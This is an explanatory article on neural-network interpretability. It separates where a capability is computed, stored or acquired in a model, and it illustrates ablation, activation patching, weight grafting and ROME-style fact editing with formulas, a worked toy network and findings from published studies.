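# Where a capability lives in a neural network: computed, stored or acquired

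## The three questions and how each is tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model that has learned the fact assigns most of the probability to "Seattle". Completing that sentence is a small example of a capability, which is something a model can do. Researchers define a capability by choosing a set of inputs and a way to score the outputs. Here the inputs are the sentence and its paraphrases, and the score is the probability of "Seattle".

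Researchers who study the insides of such networks often ask where a capability lives, which can mean three things. They may be asking where it is computed, meaning which parts of the network produce "Seattle" when the model runs on this sentence. They may be asking where it is stored, meaning which of the network's trained numbers hold the pairing of this landmark with this city. Or they may be asking where it was acquired, meaning which numbers training changed to turn a model that could not finish the sentence into one that could.

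In an ordinary database, the three questions would have the same answer, because the row that someone wrote is also the row that stores the entry and the row that a query returns. In a neural network the answers may differ, and the experiments that test each question change different things.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers learned during training that stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" in the input changes the activations from the first changed word onward but leaves every weight the same.

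Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard description. Each token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer contains a block of attention heads and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), and both blocks read the stream and add their output to it. With normalisation steps left out, layer $l$ does this:

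$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_l + \text{Attention}_l(x_l)$$

$$x_{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from the words "Space Needle" to the final "of", where the model must produce its answer. The MLP uses many neurons to process each position separately. A neuron's incoming weights determine which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the residual stream.

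A component is any part of the network that the researcher treats as one unit, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer. Every component has both weights and an output, which causes much of the ambiguity about location. For example, "the MLP at layer 17" may refer to the block's output on one prompt or to the matrices inside it.

### Computed

To find out which components compute the answer, a researcher keeps all the weights fixed, interferes with activations during a run and records the score. The simplest interference is ablation, which removes or replaces a component's output. Write $m(x)$ for the score on input $x$ and $a_c$ for the output of component $c$. The effect of ablating $c$ is

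$$A(c) = m(x) - m(x;\ a_c \leftarrow r)$$

where the arrow means that the researcher overwrites $a_c$ with a replacement $r$ and lets the rest of the network carry on. The larger the effect, the more the behaviour suffers.

The choice of $r$ can determine the result. Many experiments use zero, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Using zero may put the later layers in a state that never arose in training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that a fall in the score might reflect this abnormal state rather than the component's importance. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs disrupts the network less, though it can also produce unusual states.

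Ablation also doesn't show which information in an activation mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that on the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the activations carry several pieces of information together: the text is in English, it makes a factual statement about a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting an activation hurts the answer if any of these mattered. Activation patching tests a narrower difference by copying in an activation from a run on another prompt, which can differ only in the landmark ("The Louvre is in") or only in the language (an Italian version of the sentence).

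Patching results usually come as a fraction. The researcher takes a clean prompt, corrupts it so that the right answer disappears, and then copies one clean activation into the corrupted run:

$$\text{Restoration}(c) = \frac{m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the behaviour. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies the same ratio outside language, to a network that makes predictions from tables of data, with a predicted quantity as the score. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of patching called causal tracing, which adds random noise to the subject's words. For the Space Needle sentence, it reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" on the clean prompt and 0.001 with the noise. A patch that raised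 the probability to 0.462 would therefore score 0.461 / 0.922, or 0.5.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour on its own. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, as ablation does. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree, using an imaginary circuit in which components A and B both feed a third component, C. If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C can work with either input, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no harm because B still supplies what C needs.

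The second arrangement occurs in real transformers. Some attention heads do little until another head fails, then take over part of its work, which is one form of self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. An ablation would then show only about 30 per cent of the original head's effect. A researcher has to run both tests to find out that a component is sufficient but not necessary.

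A patching result also applies only to the contrast between the prompts used. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, ran causal tracing on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. The trace pointed to layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". This comparison uses one prompt per wording, from the demonstration of a software tool, so it shows that the computed location can change with the wording but not how often it does.

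A more basic limit is that a high restoration score doesn't show where a fact is stored. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to repair the completion, even though the head's copying was necessary, because the clean output already contains the effect of everything upstream. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, make the same objection to patching and ablation in general. Overwriting an activation also overwrites the information that had flowed into it, so the experiment can't distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it along. This isn't a problem when the question is where the answer is computed, since a component that passes the fact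 along does help produce the answer, but it is a problem when the result is used to locate where the fact is stored.

### Stored

The stored location of the Seattle fact is the set of parameters whose values make the model answer "Seattle" and not some other city. These parameters must determine the answer across different phrasings of the question, so weights that matter for only one word order don't qualify. Changing the parameters must also have little effect on other answers. Suppose one attention head carries information about any landmark to the end of any sentence. Damaging it would stop the model from answering "Seattle", but it would also stop the model from answering "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, so the head's weights don't qualify either.

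A direct test would change only the candidate weights, keep the questions and the other weights fixed, and look at both kinds of answer. Researchers have not agreed on a single procedure for this. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) is one attempt that stays close to the definition. It tests individual facts in several question formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. For each pairing of a fact with a format, the researchers trained a mask, a list of on-off switches, to pick out a small set of heads and MLP neurons. Zeroing the set had to ruin the target answer. When they replaced the subject's name with placeholder characters, copying in the set's activations from a normal run had to restore the answer. Neither intervention was supposed to disturb other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

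They fitted each mask on five paraphrases and evaluated it on two others. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, an open model, zeroing the chosen set cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy elsewhere fell by at most 8 per cent. Patching recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost to the placeholder.

This test gives only partial evidence about storage. Zeroing a neuron's activation has the same effect as zeroing its parameters, so the first part of the test does intervene on weights, and the checks on other answers rule out components that serve every fact alike. But the rescue copies activations, so the difficulty about relays applies to it too. Zeroing can also show that the answer depends on a set of weights without showing that their values specify the particular language. The weights might instead trigger something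 later that does.

The same experiment also complicates the definition of storage, because Elhelo and colleagues found different sets for the same fact in different formats. Their search forced the sets apart, but they report that the sets were almost disjoint even without that constraint. If this holds generally, the Seattle fact may be stored in different places for open and multiple-choice questions, and researchers have to specify the range of phrasings that a claim about storage covers.

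Knowledge editing changes chosen weights so that the model gives a new target answer. A successful edit does not establish that the old answer was stored in those weights. Hase and colleagues found that edits work at many layers, including layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, and they suggest that a change in one layer can override information that other layers supply. An edit may therefore add a new answer and leave the stored one intact.

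One of Benz and colleagues' examples fits that explanation, though it is again a single case. In unedited GPT2-XL, a token related to "South Africa" first entered the top ten candidates for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 39, and "South" became the top candidate three layers later. After an edit to layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top candidate from layer 24 onward. If the edit had rewritten the original entry, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence. It found that edited facts survive further training less well than facts from the original training. Its explanation, still a hypothesis, is that an edited fact sits in the modified layer while an ordinary one is spread over several.

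### Acquired

The acquired sense needs two sets of weights. During training, developers save checkpoints, each a copy of all the weights at one moment. Let $\theta_0$ be an earlier checkpoint and $\theta_1$ a later one with the same architecture. Let $\gamma$ be a mask with a 1 for every weight under test and a 0 for every other. Weight grafting copies the selected weights from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and runs the resulting network normally. With $m(\theta)$ now standing for the score of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the graft score is

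$$G(\gamma) = m\big(\theta_0 + \gamma \odot (\theta_1 - \theta_0)\big) - m(\theta_0)$$

The reverse test starts from the later model and undoes the selected changes:

$$R(\gamma) = m(\theta_1) - m\big(\theta_1 - \gamma \odot (\theta_1 - \theta_0)\big)$$

A high $G$ means that the selected changes are sufficient, or nearly so, to install the capability in the earlier model. A high $R$ means that the later model needs them. Undoing the selected changes leaves the same network as grafting in all the others, and from this it follows that

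$$R(\gamma) = \big[m(\theta_1) - m(\theta_0)\big] - G(1 - \gamma)$$

Nief and colleagues use this equivalence when they graft everything except the part they believe is responsible and check that the capability does not appear.

If the effects of separate weight changes added up, $G$ and $R$ would always agree. In an invented example where the effects don't add up, training raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.05 to 0.90. Grafting one group of weights into the early model raises the probability to 0.75, so $G$ is 0.70, a little over four fifths of the total gain. Reverting the same group in the late model lowers the probability only to 0.60, so $R$ is 0.30, about a third of the gain. Training has supplied a second route to the answer, and the group is nearly sufficient but not strictly necessary.

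Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) defined grafting this way in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on 13 tasks (that is, they gave it further, specialised training). For each task they searched for a small mask, and masks covering about 0.01 per cent of the weights recovered more than 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. At such small sizes, choosing the weights that had moved furthest worked much worse. But models fine-tuned with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, had no such small region unless the training objective also penalised movement of the weights.

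A region that small can be enough for a task only because the other 99.99 per cent of the weights keep their pretrained values and are still used. A graft score measures what has to be added to a particular starting point, so it doesn't show what the starting point already contained. This is the main reason why the place where a capability was acquired need not be the place where it is stored.

The answer also depends on which stretch of training is examined. From random initial weights to the end of pretraining, the long first phase on general text, a model goes from guessing to answering "Seattle", and the weight changes behind that gain include whatever the model needs to handle English at all. During a later round of chat training, the score on the same sentence may hardly change. In that case, the model acquired little or none of this capability during chat training, however many weights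 changed. But if the score credits only a polite full-sentence reply to "Where is the Space Needle?", chat training may account for most of the gain without having changed the weights that specify the city. We therefore can't say which weights acquired the capability until $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $m$ are specified.

The dependence on $m$ shows up in measurements. Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, another open model, and recorded when each fact became reliably retrievable in each question format. If all formats drew on one store, a fact retrievable in one format should also be retrievable in any other format the model had mastered. In 47.9 per cent of the pairs that could test this prediction, the fact was not yet retrievable at the expected checkpoint. A researcher can use such a record to date an acquisition and choose which checkpoints to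 compare, but still has to do the grafting.

*Training, learning and inference* (2026) reports a reverse test on one component at a time. The paper covers 13 training histories of nanoGPT, a small transformer, at 52 checkpoints. At each checkpoint where the capability had formed, the experimenters replaced one component with its version from just before the capability appeared, keeping the input and the rest of the network unchanged. They conclude that the output depended causally on the component versions that training had formed.

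Swaps of this kind have a problem similar to that of zero ablation. A hybrid of two checkpoints may be a network that training never produced, with parts that have not adapted to one another, and this mismatch could cause some of the fall in the score. Nief and colleagues suspect a related effect in their grafted models, where mixing features that carry the new fact with features that don't may push predictions back towards common words. Running the graft in both directions partly guards against this error, because a mismatch can more easily explain why a behaviour breaks than why it appears.

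A map of where a model currently computes something also does not predict which weights later training should change. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compared unrestricted training with training that updated only the components selected by a localisation method. The components involved in the task shifted substantially more in the restricted runs, which the paper takes as a sign that the method had selected the wrong components to update.

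### Who has drawn these distinctions

Hase and colleagues separated two of the questions in 2023. In their account, causal tracing shows where a model's representations carry factual information during a run, while editing concerns where best to intervene to change the model's output. They concluded that a successful edit need not support a claim about where the information is located, and that a mismatch between tracing and editing results does not make the tracing result wrong.

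In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a different distinction, between activation-side importance and parameter-side implementation. They argue that a module may look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier modules, while the capability is implemented mainly in other weights. To tell the two apart, they copy weights from a specialised model into its base model, which is a form of grafting. Their experiment measures acquisition over one round of specialised training, because they treat a source as relative to the difference between the two models, although their stated aim of finding where a capability is "written in parameters" sounds like storage.

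*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) distinguishes how a model computes its output from how learned algorithms emerge and change during training, and assigns the two questions to separate branches of research. It does not treat storage as a third question.

A survey that appeared as a preprint in August 2026, that is, as a paper posted ahead of peer review, comes closer to a threefold scheme, though its three terms are not the three senses. It distinguishes representational, causal and editable localisation:

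| Term in the preprint | What it means | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A readout can recover the knowledge from a few units | None exactly; a readable activation may play no part in the answer |
| Causal | Intervening on a few units changes the behaviour | Computed |
| Editable | An update to a limited region of weights changes the knowledge | Stored, but only as indirect evidence |

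The last row needs care because, as the preprint cautions, a successful update does not show that the knowledge was in the updated region. "Editable" therefore refers to where a change works, not to where the present content is stored. The table has no row for the acquired sense. The preprint classes Panigrahi and colleagues' grafting experiment as evidence about editable localisation, and it treats provenance as a question about which training examples gave rise to a behaviour. Knowing that the model learned about Seattle from a travel guide would not reveal which weights the guide had changed. The preprint lists how localisation emerges during training as an open problem.

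Other recent writing still conflates the senses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, uses "knowledge localisation" to mean both finding the components with the most causal influence on a behaviour and finding the MLP blocks that store a fact.

None of these works states the computed, stored and acquired senses together. *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026) tests two of them by measuring the effects of components in a frozen network and swapping in earlier versions of those components at the same 52 nanoGPT checkpoints. Elhelo and colleagues test for storage and record when facts appear, but they do not trace a fact's appearance to particular weight changes.

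## A small network worked by hand

The three senses come apart in a network of four components and three trained weights, small enough to work through every test by hand. Its capability is to answer 2 when the input $x$ is 1, and the score is simply the output $y$. The components are:

- E passes the input on, so $h = x$.
- A is a switch. It outputs $a = 1$ if $u \times h$ exceeds 0.5, and $a = 0$ otherwise.
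- B outputs $b = v \times a$, with $v = 2$.
- C is a backup. It outputs $c = v' \times a$, with $v' = 2$, but only when $b = 0$. Otherwise it outputs 0.

The answer is $y = b + c$. We stipulate that pretraining set $v$ and $v'$ to 2 and left $u$ at 0, and that fine-tuning changed only $u$, to 1. In the base network the switch never turns on, so B and C both multiply their weights by 0. After fine-tuning, an input of 1 turns the switch on and B supplies the 2.

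| Network | $x$ | $h$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base ($u = 0$) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned ($u = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned ($u = 1$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Ablation

In the fine-tuned network with $x = 1$, setting E's output to zero gives the switch an input of 0, so it stays off and $y$ drops to 0. Zeroing A also brings $y$ to 0, because B and C then have nothing to multiply. Zeroing B leaves $y$ at 2, because C takes over exactly when $b = 0$. Zeroing C changes nothing, since $c$ was already 0. Zeroing B and C together brings $y$ to 0. Ablating single components therefore identifies E and A but misses B and C, the two components that can supply the number.

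Philosophers of causation call this arrangement preemption, when one cause produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommended building toy models with preemption to help researchers develop methods for finding the hidden cause. Mueller expects single ablations to reveal the active cause and miss the backup. Here they miss both, because C fully compensates for the loss of B. If $v'$ were 1.4, C would compensate for 70 per cent of the loss, as some real backup heads do. Zeroing B would then lower $y$ from 2 to 1.4, so single ablations would detect B but still miss C.

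Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements on single components of an intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the main component in place and once with it removed, and check whether the effect grows. For C, the effect on $y$ is 0 with B in place and 2 with B removed. An irrelevant component would have no effect either time. To run this test, the researcher must already know about B.

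### Patching and grafting

For the patching test, we give both networks $x = 1$ and copy one activation from the fine-tuned network into the base network. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this cross-model form of patching. Copying E's output changes nothing because $h$ is 1 in both networks. Copying A's output sets $a$ to 1, which the base network's B multiplies by 2, so $y$ becomes 2. Copying B's output supplies the 2 directly, while copying C's output supplies a 0. The test therefore identifies A and B.

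B appears on this list because its output already contains the effect of the switch, although fine-tuning never changed its weight. The same caution applies to the experiment for which the method was invented, which tested a model's ability to keep track of entities in a text. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reports that copying the outputs of one group of heads from a fine-tuned model into its base, Llama-7B, was enough to raise the base to the fine-tuned model's performance. This result shows the step at which the improvement becomes available, but not whether fine-tuning changed those heads or something that feeds into them.

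The restoring test misses C for a different reason, which is that C was inactive in the run we copied from. B and C look like an OR gate, the arrangement described earlier in which either input is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that restoring tests recover every input to such a gate, but the proof applies only when both inputs are available to copy. If we zero B in the fine-tuned network, record $c = 2$, and copy that value into the base network, C restores the answer too.

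Grafting $u$ from the fine-tuned network into the base network gives $y = 2$. Grafting $v$ or $v'$ gives 0, because those weights are the same in both networks. In the notation used earlier, $G$ and $R$ are both 2 for $u$ and 0 for the other two weights.

Patching A and grafting $u$ give the same output on $x = 1$ but different outputs on $x = 0$. If the patched value $a = 1$ is kept when the input changes to $x = 0$, the output is still 2, whereas the grafted network returns 0, as the fine-tuned one does. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network as a set of equations, one for each internal variable. In those terms, a patch overwrites a variable's value during one run, while a graft changes the equation that produces the value, so the component still responds to its input.

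### Changing the stored number

None of these tests locates the number itself. To locate it, we can change a weight in the fine-tuned network and see whether the answer changes to match. Setting $v = 3$ gives $y = 3$. Raising $u$ to 1.5 instead leaves $y$ at 2, because the switch was already on. So $v$ specifies the answer, and $u$ only determines whether the network uses it.

The second copy is harder to detect. Setting $v' = 3$ has no effect while B is working, but it changes the answer to 3 when B is zeroed. The 2 is therefore stored in both $v$ and $v'$, although the network uses only one copy.

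Zeroing and restoring would not have been enough to show that A only triggers the answer. In a network with only one fact, A passes the kind of test that Elhelo and colleagues used, and so do B and C together. Changing the value of the weight distinguishes the trigger from the stored number.

Each cell below gives $y$ after the intervention. In the last column, the intervention multiplies each weight by 1.5, so $u$ becomes 1.5 and $v$ or $v'$ becomes 3.

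| Part (weight) | Zero its output in the fine-tuned network | Patch its output into the base network, $x = 1$ | Patch its output into the fine-tuned network, $x = 0$ | Graft its weight into the base network | Multiply its weight by 1.5 in the fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (none) | 0 | 0 | 2 | n/a | n/a |
| A ($u$) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B ($v$) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| C ($v'$) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
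| B and C ($v$, $v'$) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Each single-part column gives a different set of parts, and every column is correct. E and A must both work for the answer to appear. Supplying the output of either A or B is enough to produce the answer in the base network. The network acquired the capability in $u$ during fine-tuning, and the number is stored in $v$, with a spare copy in $v'$. Two people who reported that "the capability is in A" and "the capability is in B" would not disagree once each had named the test they used.

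Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, count two explanations of a network as conflicting only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way. They trained very small networks on logic functions such as XOR and enumerated every candidate circuit, meaning every subnetwork that might account for the behaviour. Several different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and by that standard they conflict. The columns of the table don't conflict, because they have different goals.

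### The choice of baseline

The two patching columns differ only at E. The first uses the base network on the same input as its contrast, and the second uses the fine-tuned network on $x = 0$. Copying $h = 1$ into the $x = 0$ run turns the switch on, and $y$ rises from 0 to 2. E carries a difference between the two inputs but not between the two networks. If a paper reported that "patching restores the answer at E" without naming the contrast, readers couldn't tell which kind of difference it had found.

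The effect of an ablation also depends on the baseline. Replacing E's output with zero destroys the answer, but replacing it with E's output from the base network leaves $y$ at 2, since that value is also 1. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same pattern in a trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, which chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin in favour of the correct answer by 27 per cent, while replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations barely changed between questions, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Like E, these neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that later parts of the network needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular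 question.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives the general reason, for an idealised network in which components add contributions to a score and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let $k_i(x)$ be the contribution of component $i$ on input $x$. Patching from a donor run into a receiving run, and ablating in the receiving run, change the score by

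$$\text{patch: } k_i(x_{\text{donor}}) - k_i(x_{\text{receiver}}) \qquad \text{ablation: } -k_i(x_{\text{receiver}})$$

Patching a component measures how much its contribution differs between two runs, while ablating it measures the size of its contribution in one run. Neither measurement limits the other. Suppose two components each contribute $-1$ on the receiving input and $3$ on the donor. The receiving score is $-2$, which means "no". Ablating either component leaves $-1$, which is still "no", but patching either one gives $3 - 1 = 2$, which means "yes". The two tests disagree even though this hypothetical network has no backup, so a mismatch between them is not enough to diagnose self-repair.

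### Two traps

Suppose a researcher suspects that $v$ stores the 2 and tries to erase it by setting $v = 0$. The answer is still 2, because C now supplies it. But $v$ did hold the number, since setting $v = 3$ changed the answer to 3. Setting $v = 0.1$ does more visible damage than setting it to 0. B's output is then not zero, so C stays inactive and $y$ falls to 0.1. To remove the number from the network, the researcher would have to change both copies.

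The other trap is an edit that changes the answer without changing the stored value. Suppose we leave all the existing weights alone and add a component, D, that outputs 1 whenever $a = 1$. The answer is now $2 + 1 = 3$. This edit is as successful as setting $v = 3$, and no choice of $x$ would distinguish the two networks, because both return 3 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. But in the network with D, $v$ and $v'$ still hold 2, so removing D restores the old answer. The networks also differ when B is zeroed, because the one with $v = 3$ falls back on C and answers 2, while the one with D answers $2 + 1 = 3$. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports a real counterpart, in which two common editing methods suppressed the original fact without erasing it.

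### What the example assumes

We know where everything is in this network because we put it there. Our most important assumption is that fine-tuning changed only a switch. Some trained models may come close to this. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports an early case in which removing 5 to 15 neurons from a fine-tuned model improved its performance on the pretraining task and reduced it on the new one. The paper's interpretation is that those neurons formed a thin "wrapper" around a capability that was still there.

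Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a similar idea on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. In their hybrid system, the base model wrote the text, and signals from the reasoning model determined when to add one of a few vectors to the base model's activations. Each vector was chosen to induce one kind of reasoning step. When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), the hybrid recovered about 76 per cent of the gap between the two models on mathematics problems. When the reasoning model had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, the hybrid recovered only 11 per cent. The assumption about $u$ therefore looks much more reasonable for the first kind of training than for the second. Even for the first kind, the support is indirect, because the vectors were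 fitted to the reasoning model's output and the experiment doesn't identify which weights training changed.

The network also has exactly one main route and one backup, and every test returns 0, 2 or 3. Effects in real models are less tidy. Yavuz also tested questions that need two facts in sequence, such as one with the answer "Scar" and the intermediate step "Simba", and patched groups of 12 neurons to make three small models prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group worked, patching either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. For the "Scar" question, the effect grew gradually as more neurons were patched. Unlike in the toy network, a researcher studying such a model has to choose how large an effect must be for a neuron to count as part of the location.

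Each component in the four-component network outputs a single number, but a real component outputs many, and researchers often patch one direction among them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses another hand-sized network to show what can go wrong. It has three hidden units and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The first and third units copy the input and the second is always 0, so the output equals the input and comes entirely from the third unit. On an input of 1, the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching from an input of 3, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes them to $(2, 1, 1)$. The output becomes 3, as if the patch had replaced the third unit, but the patch did this by activating the second unit, which is inactive when the network runs normally. In the four-component network, every successful patch restored a value that the fine-tuned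 network computes, so that example does not show this error.

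## Factual recall: where tracing points and where edits work

Nobody wrote the Seattle fact into a language model by hand, so researchers have to infer its location from experiments. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They traced the activations that produce an answer, edited the weights that produce those activations, and concluded that the middle MLP layers store facts. Their conclusion about storage is an inference, because tracing tests where the model computes the answer and editing tests whether a change to the weights succeeds.

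### Tracing a fact

Causal tracing uses three runs of the model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input representations of the subject's tokens ("Space", "Need" and "le"). The model can still read the rest of the sentence, but it has lost much of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns.
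3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its clean value.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is the effect of that activation. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of effects.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last subject token ("le" in the example) recovered 8.7 percentage points, a little under half of the loss. This peak on the subject was the new finding. A second peak, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, was unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

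They then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single block made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. On the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. A peak "at layer 17" in this map therefore refers to layers 13 to 22.

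In a further test, the researchers restored an activation on the subject but kept the MLPs at that token at their corrupted outputs. Restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring them in higher layers still did. This suggests that the middle MLPs add something the answer depends on, rather than only passing information along.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output properties that the model has memorised about it. In their account, these outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. Other researchers have tested this copying step by blocking attention between positions. The last subject token is not always the important one. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the trace pointed to "Mitsubishi" rather than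 "Electric".

### Writing a new fact into an MLP

To get from activations to weights, Meng and colleagues treated an MLP as a key-value memory, which returns a stored value when given the matching key. Benz and colleagues describe two versions of this idea. In one, which goes back to Geva and colleagues in 2021, each neuron is a separate entry, with its incoming weights as the key and its outgoing weights as the value. In the other, which Meng and colleagues adopted, the key $k$ is the whole pattern of neuron activations, and the matrix of outgoing weights, $W$, maps it to the value $v = Wk$. One matrix can then hold many facts, and a single weight may contribute to all of them.

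Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes $W$ at one layer. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it first records the key $k_*$ that the layer produces at the last subject token, averaged over 50 short random openings. It then searches for a value $v_*$. When the search puts this vector in place of the MLP's output, the model should answer "Paris" and still complete "Space Needle is a" much as before. Finally, it updates the matrix:

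$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is "rank-one", meaning that it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$.

An invented example with two-number keys shows the effect. Let the Space Needle have key $(1, 0)$ and the Eiffel Tower $(0, 1)$, let the value $(1, 0)$ mean Seattle and $(0, 1)$ mean Paris, and let $C$ be the identity matrix. If $W$ is also the identity matrix, both landmarks start with the right city. The edit gives

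$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer now returns $(0, 1)$, or Paris, for the Space Needle, and still does for the Eiffel Tower. But the output for a third landmark, whose key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with the Space Needle's, changes from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. ROME uses $C$ to keep such interference small for the keys the layer usually receives.

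Meng and colleagues tested the method with 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, using CounterFact, their dataset of true facts paired with false replacements. The new answer became more likely than the old one for almost every edited prompt and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the true answer was more likely than the false one in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. When they varied the layer and token, edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits at layer 18, close to the tracing peak, carried over best to other wordings. They took this match as confirmation that the MLPs with the decisive activations also store the facts.

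### The step from activations to storage

That conclusion does not follow from either experiment. The tracing result has the relay problem described earlier, because a clean activation on the last subject token may only be passing the fact along.

The edit is also limited evidence of where the fact was originally stored. ROME finds $v_*$ by running the rest of the model and checking whether "Paris" comes out, so any vector that produces "Paris" will work, even if it resembles nothing the layer contributed before. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well. If they are right, a successful edit at layer 17 shows that the layer can hold the fact, but the original may have been in layer 14.

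The match between the two peaks is still evidence, but both peaks come from averages across facts. They could match even if the trace for an individual fact did not predict where an edit to that fact works best.

### Does the trace predict the edit?

Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing with a window of five layers and recorded the largest restored fraction at each layer, over all tokens. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

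$$\text{Edit success} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

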